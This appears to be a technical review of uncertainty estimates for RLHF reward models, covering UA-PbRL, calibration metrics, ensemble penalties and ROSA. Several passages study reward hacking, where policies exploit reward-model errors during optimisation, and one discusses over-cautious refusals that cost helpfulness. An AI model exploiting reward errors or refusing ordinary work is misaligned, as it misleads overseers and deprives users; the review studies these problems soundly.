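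The network may soften the effect by giving similar trajectories similar parameters, so that a rare trajectory borrows evidence from its neighbours. (The printed training objective for this network has another problem. It scores a loss as −log φ instead of log(1 − φ), so a win and a loss cancel exactly. Taken literally, an item with 50 wins and 50 losses would get the same prior as one with no comparisons.)

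### Where the spread comes from

The update rule gives each item a single reward, but the policy stage needs a distribution, so UA-PbRL trains a transformer to predict the mean and standard deviation of the reward at every step. During training, it samples a trajectory's reward from these predictions, applies the update rule a fixed number of times, and penalises the squared distance between the sampled and updated rewards.

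Xu and colleagues argue that the updated draws stay somewhat scattered because the iteration stops early, and that they are less scattered when a and b are large. But as with the random draws that Lou and colleagues tried, the loss is lowest when the standard deviation is zero and every draw is at the MAP solution. Any remaining spread in UA-PbRL therefore depends on how long the updates and training continue.

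In a small grid world with two routes to a goal, the learned spread did increase where individual trajectories were rare. On the safe route, where the recorded trajectories were nearly identical, the standard deviation was 0.003 or less per step. In the risky area, where random moves made trajectories vary, it was mostly between 0.05 and 0.09. When the researchers raised the share of labels favouring the risky route from 60% to 80%, the gap in mean reward grew but the spread stayed about the same, so label disagreement doesn't explain the spread.

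The team has not always described the uncertainty in this way. *Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2024) presents much the same method as a way to handle the aleatoric uncertainty that comes from people's diverse backgrounds. *Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment for Diffusion Policies* (Miao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) again uses a Beta prior for inconsistent preferences between groups of users, but trains robot policies without a reward model.

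### Avoiding the worst outcomes

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average return, where the return is the total reward over an episode. UA-PbRL instead predicts a distribution of returns for each action, as a set of quantiles, and maximises the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average of the worst returns (the worst 10% in most of the experiments).

Suppose one route always returns 50, and another returns 80 nine times out of ten and −60 once. The second has the higher mean, 66 against 50, but its 10% CVaR is −60, so a risk-averse policy takes the first. A 10% quantile marks only where the worst tenth begins, whereas CVaR also reflects how bad the outcomes beyond that point are. (The paper's formal definition takes a supremum, which would select the best outcomes. Its experiments average the worst ones.)

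Rewards already collected count towards the final return, so the policy subtracts each new reward from a running threshold. It then chooses the action whose possible returns fall short of the threshold by the least on average. In the robot experiments, the policy learns only from recorded trajectories, and an extra penalty lowers the predicted returns of actions missing from the data.

The distribution of returns mixes uncertainty about the reward with randomness in the world. A wide distribution may mean that people rarely compared such trajectories, or that the robot is on slippery ground.

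### Mazes and robots

Xu and colleagues built three mazes and two robot navigation tasks, each with a risky region where random noise disturbs the robot's movement. They used artificial labels, and in the mazes the risky route won 60% of comparisons. The table compares UA-PbRL with a risk-averse policy trained on an ensemble of reward models, and gives means and standard deviations over four training runs with 100 test episodes each.

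| Task | Mean reward: ensemble | Mean reward: UA-PbRL | Worst 10%: ensemble | Worst 10%: UA-PbRL | Risky steps: ensemble | Risky steps: UA-PbRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze 1 | 25 ± 4 | 33 ± 34 | −60 ± 0 | −17 ± 59 | 172 ± 20 | 86 ± 86 |
| Maze 2 | 66 ± 5 | 65 ± 11 | 48 ± 8 | 53 ± 11 | 98 ± 16 | 5 ± 7 |
| Maze 3 | 68 ± 11 | 70 ± 15 | 19 ± 69 | 49 ± 55 | 54 ± 47 | 28 ± 33 |
| Ant robot | −1,677 ± 70 | −1,896 ± 70 | −2,592 ± 102 | −2,215 ± 99 | 51 ± 6 | 22 ± 4 |
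| Swimmer robot | −2,791 ± 200 | −2,913 ± 184 | −3,792 ± 265 | −3,498 ± 231 | 220 ± 29 | 114 ± 12 |

UA-PbRL spent fewer steps in the risky region in every task, and the difference was clear in the second maze and with both robots. Its worst episodes were also better on average, but in the mazes the runs varied so much that these gains could be due to chance. UA-PbRL's caution often reduced its reward. On the Swimmer task it had the lowest mean reward of all seven methods tested, and in the first maze it averaged 33 ± 34, compared with 48 ± 16 for a method that learns directly from preferences.

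Because the risky regions had both noisy movement and rarely compared trajectories, a policy could avoid them for either reason. An ablation that kept the risk-averse policy stage but used a fixed Beta(1, 1) prior helps separate the two. The Ant robot spent 44 steps in the risky region with the fixed prior and 22 with the learned one, while the Swimmer spent 252 and 114. So the learned prior seems to have helped, even though it counts the comparisons twice.

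In another test, on simulated walking and running robots, people provided the labels, and the researchers added random penalties for moving too fast or leaning too far. UA-PbRL had a higher mean reward than every other method tested on three of the four datasets. On one of these, it scored 679 ± 1, against 518 ± 7 for the risk-averse ensemble. On the fourth dataset it matched a standard reward model, at 551 ± 17 against 553 ± 23. Xu and colleagues attribute the gains to fast and unstable movement being rare in the data. A method like this avoids rare behaviour, which helps only if the dangerous behaviour is also rare.

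### The language model test

For text, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3-8B on PKU-SafeRLHF-10K, which contains 10,000 human comparisons that prioritised safety. They followed *Safe RLHF* (2023), whose framework uses PPO to train on new responses from the policy, so only the preference labels were offline. UA-PbRL used a distributional version of PPO with 128 quantiles and the same 10% risk level. A new response has no recorded wins or losses, so its reward depends entirely on how the networks generalise.

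The dataset is also a poor test of a method based on comparison counts, because the amount of evidence hardly varies between responses. The 10,000 comparisons came from a larger set that Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe in *BeaverTails*. That set has 30,207 responses and 30,144 comparisons, so each response appears in about two comparisons on average. Three quarters of the prompts have exactly three responses, which labellers ranked. In a typical trio, one response has two wins, one has a win and a loss, and one has two losses. In the grid world, by contrast, some trajectory segments appeared in one comparison and others in more than a thousand.

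Xu and colleagues reason that harmful sentences are uncertain because they are rare in training data. But labellers marked 57% of responses in the larger set as unsafe. Harmful responses were the minority in the 10,000 comparisons because the researchers had selected for safe ones.

They tested the policies on 280 prompts from 14 harm categories, and GPT-4o judged which of two answers was more harmless. The table shows how often each trained policy beat its starting model. The prompt counts were calculated from the percentages. Distributional Preference Learning (DPL) was a second baseline.

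| Model | Standard RLHF | DPL | UA-PbRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 53.2% (149) | 60.7% (170) | 61.1% (171) |
| Llama-3-8B | 59.3% (166) | 62.9% (176) | 65.7% (184) |

With 280 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. UA-PbRL beats standard RLHF by 22 prompts for the smaller model and 18 for the larger. If the two methods' win rates are treated as independent, these gaps are 1.9 and 1.6 standard errors of the difference, which together suggest a real improvement. But the paper reports no repeated training runs for this test, so a lucky run could account for part of the gains.

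The win rates also leave out ties. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) used evaluation prompts from the same Safe RLHF code and recorded ties in 14% to 45% of comparisons. If ties were as common here, a win rate of 53% could mean that the trained model rarely lost. If the judge had to pick a winner, the same rate could mean that the model did little better than its starting point.

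Xu and colleagues describe these win rates as an analysis of the increase in evasive responses, but they do not count evasive responses separately. Both refusals and safe, useful answers can win on harmlessness. Their one published example is a request for ways to falsify passports. The standard RLHF model lists several, while the UA-PbRL model declines and then suggests asking on Quora or Reddit. Without a matching test of helpfulness on ordinary prompts, nobody can tell how much less useful the extra caution made the model.

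The comparison with DPL is the best test of whether counting comparisons helped. The researchers also gave DPL a risk-averse policy stage, so the two methods differ mainly in their reward models. UA-PbRL led DPL by one prompt with TinyLlama and by eight with Llama 3, and both margins are well within what chance could produce. UA-PbRL's advantage over standard RLHF may therefore come from risk aversion alone.

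## Testing whether the uncertainty estimates are accurate

A policy can improve for reasons unrelated to the uncertainty estimates used in its training, as UA-PbRL's language models may have done, so researchers also need to test the estimates themselves. Nobody observes the true reward, so researchers cannot directly compare each score's estimated uncertainty with its actual error. Pan and colleagues came closer by using ratings of single responses, but most datasets contain only comparisons between responses. Researchers therefore usually check predictions and bounds against labellers' choices on held-out pairs.

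### Tests that need only comparisons

Accuracy, also called the win rate, is the share of pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher reward. It ignores uncertainty.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far predicted probabilities are from observed frequencies. The evaluator sorts the predictions into bins by probability, finds the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. Suppose a reward model gives 50 responses a 60% chance of winning their comparisons and another 50 a 90% chance. If 28 of the first group win (56%) and 40 of the second (80%), the gaps are 4 and 10 percentage points, and the ECE is 0.07.

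This calculation has to include each pair in both orders, because datasets usually store the preferred response first, and counting only that order would make the observed frequency 100% in every bin. With both orders, a model that predicts 50% for every pair has an ECE of zero, so a low ECE means little unless the model is also accurate. A low ECE also doesn't show which predictions are wrong because the model had too little data, as Gleave and Irving's results illustrate.

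Testing the uncertainty estimate u itself requires bounds on the preference probability. *RewardUQ* derives these from an interval for each response, r − c·u to r + c·u, where c sets the width. The expected bound calibration error (EBCE) penalises the bounds only when the rate at which labellers prefer the response is above the upper bound or below the lower one. Very wide intervals always pass, so the test can't show whether the bounds are useful.

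*RewardUQ* therefore also counts a prediction as confident if the two responses' intervals do not overlap. A good model makes many confident correct predictions and few confident wrong ones. If A is the accuracy, and CT and CF are the confident correct and confident wrong predictions as shares of all pairs, the ranking score is

CT / (A + α·(1 − A)) − CF / ((1 − A) + α·A)

The study sets α to 0.2. If a model gets 75 of 100 pairs right and is confident on 45 of those and on 5 of the wrong ones, its score is 0.45/0.80 − 0.05/0.40 = 0.44. The table compares this case with others.

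| Model, tested on 100 pairs | Correct | Confident and correct | Confident and wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident mostly when correct | 75 | 45 | 5 | 0.44 |
| Confident on every pair | 75 | 75 | 25 | 0.31 |
| Confident on a random 60 pairs | 75 | 45 | 15 | 0.19 |
| Never confident | 75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| More accurate, confident on every pair | 85 | 85 | 15 | 0.50 |

The last model gets the highest score although its uncertainty estimates distinguish nothing, so a good score can come from accuracy alone. The ranking also depends on α. At α = 0 the score ignores overall accuracy, and the first two models in the table get 0.40 and 0. At α = 1 they get 0.40 and 0.50. Their order reverses at an α of about 0.43.

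The overlap rule can also be too strict, because it adds the two responses' uncertainties even when their reward estimates share most of their error. In the earlier example of a linear head with two features, the responses at (0, 3) and (0, 2) have uncertainties of 1.34 and 0.89. With c at 0.5, their intervals overlap unless the rewards differ by more than 1.12, even though half a standard deviation of the difference is only 0.22.

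### The RewardUQ comparison

The study tested four methods: an ensemble of 20 small heads on a frozen network, an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, Monte Carlo dropout with 20 random passes through a DPO-trained policy, and a Bayesian linear head. The researchers started from either general Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters or Skywork-Reward-V2 models with 0.6 to 8 billion. The Skywork models are Qwen3 models already fine-tuned as reward models on about 26 million comparisons. Because the adapter and dropout methods need more compute, the researchers ran them only on starting models of up to 4 billion parameters.

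The researchers trained each model for a single pass over one of three datasets: UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons), Skywork (77,000) or the mixture used for the Tulu 3 model (273,000). They chose each method's settings on about 1,000 held-out UltraFeedback comparisons, excluding settings with an ECE above 0.05 or an EBCE above 0.01 and then picking the one with the highest ranking score. For the final test, they used RewardBench and averaged the results over its four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning.

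The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the ensemble of heads scored higher on UltraFeedback. The paper presents these scores only in charts. The width setting c was 0.5 for the Bayesian head and 2 for the ensemble of heads and for dropout. A smaller c makes more predictions count as confident, so the differences between methods depend partly on this choice.

The starting model mattered more than the method, especially for the two methods with frozen networks. These two did worse than the adapter and dropout methods, which can adjust the network itself, when all started from general Qwen3 models. Starting from a reward model raised accuracy as well as the share of confident correct predictions, so the higher scores can't be attributed to better uncertainty estimates alone. Most earlier studies started from general models, and the researchers think a reward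 model could have given them better results.

As model size increased, the ranking score improved by smaller and smaller amounts, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. The rate of confident wrong predictions fell more slowly than the rate of confident correct ones rose. The formula also contributes, because it penalises confident mistakes more heavily as accuracy improves. One such mistake per 100 pairs lowers the score by 0.025 at 75% accuracy and by 0.036 at 90%.

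Calibration on RewardBench was reasonable, with ECE mostly below 0.10 and EBCE below 0.04. However, the bounds from the ensemble of heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model became much less reliable. The limits during selection had been 0.05 for ECE and 0.01 for EBCE, so calibration may have worsened even between two ordinary sets of comparisons.

ECE figures from different papers are hard to compare, even on the same benchmark, because papers can calculate ECE differently. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.267 on RewardBench for a 32-billion-parameter baseline model and 0.052 for its own best model, but it calculates ECE after grouping scores into three categories (bad, normal and good).

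### Uncertainty on responses that training has changed

*RewardUQ* trains no policies, because the researchers wanted to evaluate the uncertainty estimates separately from the other choices that affect PPO and DPO. Its results therefore don't show whether the estimates remain accurate on responses written by an optimised policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment of the subject, lists the growth of reward errors during optimisation among the field's most important open problems.

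Uncertainty helps find mistakes on unfamiliar responses that nobody has optimised against the reward model. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 6,766 comparisons. It predicts the difference in reward between two responses, which avoids the arbitrary constant in single rewards, and its uncertainty grows with the pair's distance from the training data. Uncertainty was higher on RewardBench and RM-Bench than on pairs from the original dataset, and accuracy fell as uncertainty rose.

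They then let DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, judge some of the RM-Bench pairs instead.

| Pairs judged by DeepSeek-R1 | Accuracy on RM-Bench |
|---|---|
| None | 68.0% |
| A random 44% | 77.1% |
| The most uncertain 44% | 81.9% |
| All | 88.1% |

Choosing by uncertainty thus caught more of the mistakes that DeepSeek-R1 could correct than choosing at random did. The advantage was largest in mathematics and code, where DeepSeek-R1 was also furthest ahead of the reward model. The estimate may therefore be better at detecting unfamiliar subjects than at detecting individual errors.

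Responses written to exploit a reward model are a harder test of its uncertainty estimates. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained two reward models with different random seeds on labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They measured disagreement as one model's score minus a multiple of the other's. This disagreement was almost uncorrelated with the gold reward on ordinary responses (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 on responses from a policy trained to maximise the disagreement.

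This suggests that very high disagreement is a useful warning and that small differences are mostly noise. But the policy was trained to produce responses that one model scored high and the other scored low. Ordinary training against the average score can produce responses that both models overrate, which disagreement would not reveal. The measure also rises whenever the second model gives a low score, so some of the correlation may reflect how well that model identifies bad answers.

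Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no statistic calculated from an ensemble's scores can reveal its members' shared errors without outside evidence or further assumptions. They also tested five reward models on mathematics problems with known answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems, and 44 problems had at least one correct answer. Picking the answer with the highest average score was correct on 12 problems, and adding a penalty for disagreement raised this to 13. If disagreement had clearly marked the overrated answers, the penalty should have helped more, although a test with so few correct answers could miss a modest benefit.

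Estimates on new material can also be mostly too high or mostly too low. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) studied process reward models, which estimate the chance that a language model will correctly complete a partial solution. Without recalibration, these models consistently overestimated this chance, especially for weaker language models. The paper's recalibration method brought the average error close to zero, but the other methods it tested did poorly on unfamiliar competition problems.

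*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) also found overestimation, which was greater on unfamiliar problems. It separates the reward model's error from the error caused by having a different policy complete the solution. If a weaker policy takes over, the old policy's success rates are too high even if the reward model learned them perfectly. This second error doesn't arise when a reward model scores finished answers, so overestimation may be smaller in ordinary preference learning.

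Few studies follow uncertainty through a whole training run. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports on three 14-billion-parameter policies trained against an ensemble of three reward models. Average disagreement was 1.80, 2.03 and 2.09, and the measure of damage from overoptimization rose in the same order, from 31 to 43 to 146. Three runs are too few to establish a relationship, and the damage measure is unreliable. It compares the learned and true rewards after dividing each by its starting value, and in one run the difference reached about −3 million. The formula would give a number of that size if the first batch contained no correct answers.

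*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) provides better evidence. It tested a judge model on a 1.7-billion-parameter policy's own answers throughout reinforcement learning, with an answer key showing whether each of the 25,600 samples in a run was correct. The judge's ECE was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a baseline judge built on the same model, and neither had seen this policy's answers during calibration. The average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, and the gap between them stayed flat. A judge can therefore remain calibrated through at least some change in the policy. However, the test covered only predictions of whether answers were correct and did not examine a separate estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

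Open-ended writing has no answer key, so researchers have to measure a reward model's errors against a gold reward model or another judge. Afrin and Shihab show that noise in this judge shifts the measured error of every ensemble member by the same amount, so the noise looks like an error the members share. In one of their tests, averaging four reward models reduced the error only as much as averaging about 1.5 independent ones would, but some of the apparent shared error could have come from noise in the judge. Using two judges with independent errors would remove this effect. The two judges they compared had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so the same uncertainty estimate could look accurate against one judge and useless against another.

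## Subtracting uncertainty from the reward

The simplest way to use an uncertainty estimate in training is to replace the ensemble's scores with a single conservative score. The rest of the pipeline stays the same. The policy still generates new responses, PPO or best-of-n still favours those with high rewards, and the human labels stay fixed.

### Mean, minimum and variance penalty

Coste and colleagues compared three ways to turn the scores r₁ to r_N into one reward:

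- The mean rule uses the average score, r̄.
- The minimum rule uses the lowest score.
- The variance penalty uses r̄ − λ·v, where v = (1/N) · Σ (rᵢ − r̄)² is the variance of the scores and λ is the uncertainty weight.

The mean rule adds no caution, because a single member that badly overrates a response still raises the average. The minimum rule prevents this as long as at least one member does not overrate the response, and it has no setting to tune. However, a single member that underrates a good response is enough to give it a low reward. The variance penalty lies between the two for moderate values of λ. As with other measures of disagreement, the minimum rule and the variance penalty need centred scores.

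Suppose eight of ten members score response A at 2 and the other two score it at −3, while all ten score response B at 0.8. A's variance is 4.

| Response | Mean | Minimum | Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The mean ranks A higher, and the other two rules rank B higher. The scores can't show which choice is better, because they would look the same whether the two outlying members were responding to an invented citation, which would make B better, or merely penalising long sentences, which would make A better.

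### An adversary who pays for changes

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. They treat a response's reward as uncertain, with a distribution p, which for an ensemble puts equal weight on each member's score. An imaginary adversary can replace p with another distribution Q to make the response look worse, but has to pay for the change. The response's effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

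minimum over Q of: (average of r under Q) + β · KL(Q ‖ p)

Hahami and colleagues set the adversary's penalty coefficient equal to the KL coefficient β, which scales the policy's penalty for moving away from the reference model. They note that the two coefficients could differ.

To solve the problem, define a distribution that shifts weight towards low rewards:

Q\*(r) = p(r) · exp(−r/β) / C, where C = E[exp(−r/β)]

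E is the average over p. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r = −β log(Q\*(r)/p(r)) − β log C. Putting this expression for r into the adversary's total turns it into

β · KL(Q ‖ Q\*) − β log C

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The adversary therefore does best by choosing Q\*, and the effective reward is

−β log E[exp(−r/β)]

This is the entropic risk measure, which according to *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (2025) belongs to a family of risk measures from mathematical finance.

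For response A with β at 4, the adversary raises the weight on the two low scores from 20% to 47%. This lowers the average reward from 1.0 to −0.33, and adding the penalty of 0.71 for changing the weights gives an effective reward of 0.38. With β at 0.25, the penalty is weaker, so the adversary puts nearly all the weight on the low scores. The average falls to −3, and adding the penalty of 0.40 gives an effective reward of −2.6.

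The three rules follow from this formula:

- When β is very large, the adversary can't afford any change, and the effective reward approaches the mean.
- When β approaches zero, changes cost nothing, and the effective reward approaches the minimum.
- For values in between, expanding the logarithm gives the mean, minus the variance divided by 2β, plus further terms that depend on the shape of the distribution. For a normal distribution the further terms are zero, which leaves the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

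The table applies the exact formula and the normal approximation to response A.

| β | λ = 1/(2β) | Exact formula | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1.42 | −1.00 |
| 0.25 | 2 | −2.60 | −7.00 |

At β = 4 and β = 1, the variance penalty is too small because variance does not reflect that the outlying scores are all low. At β = 0.25, the penalized reward is −7, which is far below any member's score and which no reweighting of the ten scores could produce. B has an effective reward of 0.8, so under the exact formula A wins only if β is above about 11.

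Another flaw of the variance penalty is that it can lower a response's reward when a member's score for it rises. If all ten members score a response at 0 and one then raises its score to 5, the mean rises to 0.5 but the variance rises to 2.25. With λ at 0.5, the reward falls from 0 to −0.63. Under the exact formula, a higher score from any member always raises the reward.

Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles, because a few scores are not enough to estimate the shape of the distribution well. The exact formula also tends to give too high a value in small ensembles, which may contain no low-scoring models. If a fifth of the reward models a developer could train would score A at −3, an ensemble of five would include none of them about a third of the time, and every rule would then give A the full reward of 2.

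Setting λ to 1/(2β) leaves one less setting to tune, but it gives extreme values at the KL coefficients that developers use. Coste and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.01 in many of their PPO runs, which would make λ 50 instead of the 0.5 they chose. Response A's reward would then be −199. The exact formula would give −2.98, almost the same as the minimum rule. A developer who wants a milder reduction in reward has to give the adversary a separate, larger penalty coefficient, which is a new setting to tune. Hahami and colleagues ran no experiments, so their work doesn't show which coefficient would be best.

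### Why averaging without an adversary gives a bonus

Uncertainty can also raise the effective reward. In the exact solution of the training objective, each response's reference probability is multiplied by exp(r/β). If r is uncertain, it may seem natural to average this factor over the possible rewards. The result is the same as training on an effective reward of

β log E[exp(r/β)]

This is at least as high as the mean, because a reward above the mean raises the exponential more than a reward equally far below the mean lowers it. With β at 1, a reward of 1 multiplies the probability by 2.72 and a reward of −1 multiplies it by 0.37. If both are equally likely, the average factor is 1.54, the same as for a guaranteed reward of 0.43, although the mean reward is 0. For a normal distribution, the bonus over the mean is the variance divided by 2β, which equals the adversary's penalty. Response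 A gets 1.38 with β at 4 and 1.94 with β at 0.25.

An identity in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains the symmetry. With the positive sign, the formula equals the highest value of average reward minus the KL penalty that any reweighting of p can reach. In effect, a helper who makes the response look better replaces the adversary.

Hahami and colleagues present the bonus as the Bayesian treatment of an uncertain reward, but the bonus depends on what one averages. The training objective is linear in the reward, so averaging the whole objective over p replaces the reward with its mean and adds no bonus or penalty. If p correctly described what the developer should believe about the true reward, training on the mean reward would give the best expected result, and any penalty would make that result worse.

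Pessimism still makes sense for two reasons. First, an ensemble only roughly approximates a correct p, and training favors responses that the ensemble scores too highly. Second, a developer may care more about avoiding terrible answers than about getting excellent ones.

### Small-model results from 2023

Coste and colleagues tested the rules with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. In the main experiments, the ensemble had five 44-million-parameter reward models, trained with different random seeds on the same pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. The gold model labeled the pairs, and in some experiments the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people.

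In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, the ensembles reached a final gold reward up to about 30% higher than the single reward models' average when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. With noisy labels, averaging the ensemble's rewards still led to overoptimization, but taking the minimum or penalizing variance did not.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. The minimum rule and the variance penalty reduced it but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty. A coefficient of 0.01 was enough, with no notable loss of gold reward. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which significantly lowered the final gold reward. With the smaller KL penalty, the policies trained with the ensembles stayed close to their best performance even when training ran for 10,000 steps instead of 3,000.

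With noisy labels, the variance of the ensemble members' scores rose to about 2.5 times its starting value when PPO trained on their mean, but by only about 20% with a variance penalty (λ = 0.1). The penalty thus worked by keeping the policy to responses that the members scored similarly.

The 75% gain overstates the improvement, because a percentage change in reward depends on where the scale's zero is. Win rates are easier to interpret. The table shows how often the gold model preferred the response obtained with the ensemble to one obtained with a single reward model. All comparisons use 25% label noise.

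| Method and reward model size | Mean rule | Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, 7M | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-n, 44M | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-n, 1.3B | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| PPO, 7M | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| PPO, 1.3B | 56.2% | 63.1% |

The penalty added 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points in best-of-n, where most of the benefit came from averaging, and 7 to 8 points in PPO. The PPO win rates varied by 3 to 4 points depending on which single reward model was the baseline, so the exact gains are uncertain.

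These results justify a penalty when the policy moves far from its starting point. But the gold model's labels contained only random errors, unlike the systematic mistakes of real labellers, and penalizing disagreement cannot remove a flaw that all ensemble members share.

### Making uncertain moves more expensive

*Towards Reliable Alignment* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024) and *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) leave the reward unchanged and adjust the KL penalty instead. Both first measure how much reward models vary when retrained on the same data. The researchers fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on about 50,000 comparisons, froze it, and trained ten linear output heads. For preferred responses from RewardBench, the median variance of the ten scores was above 3 in every category. The difference between the scores of preferred and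 rejected responses also varied considerably, so the heads disagree by more than an arbitrary constant added to each one's scores.

This is a lot of variation for heads that share one network, and some of it probably comes from their random starting weights. Training lasted 2,060 steps with a learning rate of at most 0.00001, so a typical weight could move by only about 0.01, and starting weights are usually at least that large. Longer training might have brought the heads closer together without any new data.

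The variance v of a response's scores then sets the price of changing its probability. The policy maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β · v(x, y) · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

The policy receives a larger penalty for making a doubtful response more likely than for doing the same with a well-supported one. But if the reference model already gives a doubtful response often, the policy can keep giving it without a penalty.

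Both papers state that the best policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/(βv)), and compare the ratio of reward to variance with the Sharpe ratio in finance. This formula is wrong because the proof divides each response's term by its own variance, which changes the problem. Suppose β is 1 and the reference model gives two responses equally often. The first has a reward of 1 and a variance of 4, and the second has a reward of 0.8 and a variance of 1. The exponents are 0.25 and 0.8, which favours the second response. Subtracting 2 from both rewards shouldn't change the best policy, but the exponents become −0.25 and −1.2, which favours the first. The true optimum gives the second response 73% in both cases. The mistake doesn't affect the experiments, which optimise the objective directly with PPO.

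The researchers trained 40 GPT-2 policies per method in the 2024 study and 80 in the 2025 study. In both studies, a separate reward model with 8 billion parameters scored the policies.

| Study | Ordinary PPO: mean | Ordinary PPO: variance | Variance-weighted: mean | Variance-weighted: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.34 | 0.060 | 0.22 | 0.012 |
| 2025 | 0.31 | 0.076 | 0.34 | 0.012 |

The 2024 result shows how much caution can reduce the average gain. The reference model scored 0.19, so the cautious policies improved on it by 0.03 and the ordinary ones by 0.15, although the researchers had tuned β so that both moved equally far from the reference model. The cautious policies were more consistent, but their average gain was so small that, if the scores were roughly normal, about 39% of them fell below the reference model's average, compared with 27% of the ordinary ones. The worst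 cautious policies were still better than the worst ordinary ones.

In the 2025 study, by contrast, the average rewards of the two methods did not differ significantly, and only 5% of the cautious policies did worse than the reference model, against 29% of the ordinary ones. The policies in the 2024 study continued the openings of film reviews with at most ten tokens, while those in the 2025 study responded to prompts from chat benchmarks.

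Banerjee and colleagues also tested models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, using language models as judges. For each response, the judge gave a range for how different people would rate its style. Training used a random number from this range as the reward, and the evaluation used the midpoint. The cautious method again lowered the risk of doing worse than the reference model, from 36% to 7% in one case but only from 48% to 41% in another. This test suits the method unusually well, because the researchers added the noise themselves and gave the method its exact size for every response. The advantage shrank when they narrowed the range of possible ratings, which made the uncertainty vary less between responses. If every response had the same variance, the method would be an ordinary KL penalty with a different coefficient.

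### Noisy judges and diverse answers

A cautious reward discourages answers on which the reward models disagree. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, propose keeping several kinds of answer instead, since any of them might be right. In their method, ROSA (Randomized Objectives, Set Actions), the policy generates a set of answers to each prompt, and the set's score under each reward function is that of its best answer. Training maximises the average of these scores across reward functions. An answer that scores well under only one reward function is therefore still useful if no other answer in the set does well under that function.

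ROSA was tested by training a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on mathematics problems with a panel of eight judges. Each judge gave a reward of 1 to answers that matched its target and 0 to all others. The number of judges with the correct target was set to six, three or one. With wrong judges on the panel, ROSA did better than ordinary training on the average reward and better than two cautious rules, the minimum and the mean minus one standard deviation. On unseen competition problems, the ROSA policy was also more likely to find the right answer in at least one of several attempts. The paper presents these results only in charts.

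The experiment severely disadvantages the cautious rules. The table shows the reward each rule gives to a correct answer. Every rule gives 0 to an answer that all judges reject.

| Judges with the correct target | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation | Exponential formula, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 3 of 8 | 0.38 | 0 | −0.11 | 0.27 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.13 | 0 | −0.21 | 0.08 |

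No answer can satisfy all the judges when their targets differ, so the minimum score is always 0 and the policy learns nothing. Subtracting the standard deviation is even worse when most judges are wrong, because a correct answer then gets a lower reward than an answer every judge rejects. This is the flaw described above, in which a higher score from one member can lower the reward. The exponential formula does not have this flaw, but the study did not test it. The study also did not test a smaller penalty, such as half a standard deviation, which would have kept the reward positive with three correct judges. The results are strong evidence against these two rules when most judges are wrong, and weaker evidence against caution in general.

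ROSA also has a drawback when users see only one answer. Suppose three of eight judges favour the correct answer and the other five each favour a different wrong one. The correct answer has the highest average reward, so a policy that maximised the average perfectly would always give it. According to GX-Chen and colleagues' formula for the best ROSA policy, a policy trained with eight answers per prompt would give the correct answer only 27% of the time. At least one of eight attempts would be correct 92% of the time, which is useful if someone can check the answers. A policy trained with two answers per prompt would give the correct answer 69% of the time.

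### The cost of too much caution

Too large a penalty can remove good answers along with bad ones. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that excessive pessimism underestimates good policies, so training excludes them, and argues that a KL penalty adds unnecessary caution. Pessimism is also meant to correct scores that are too high. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) found signs that its own pessimistic method may be too conservative when the reward model already scores responses far too low.

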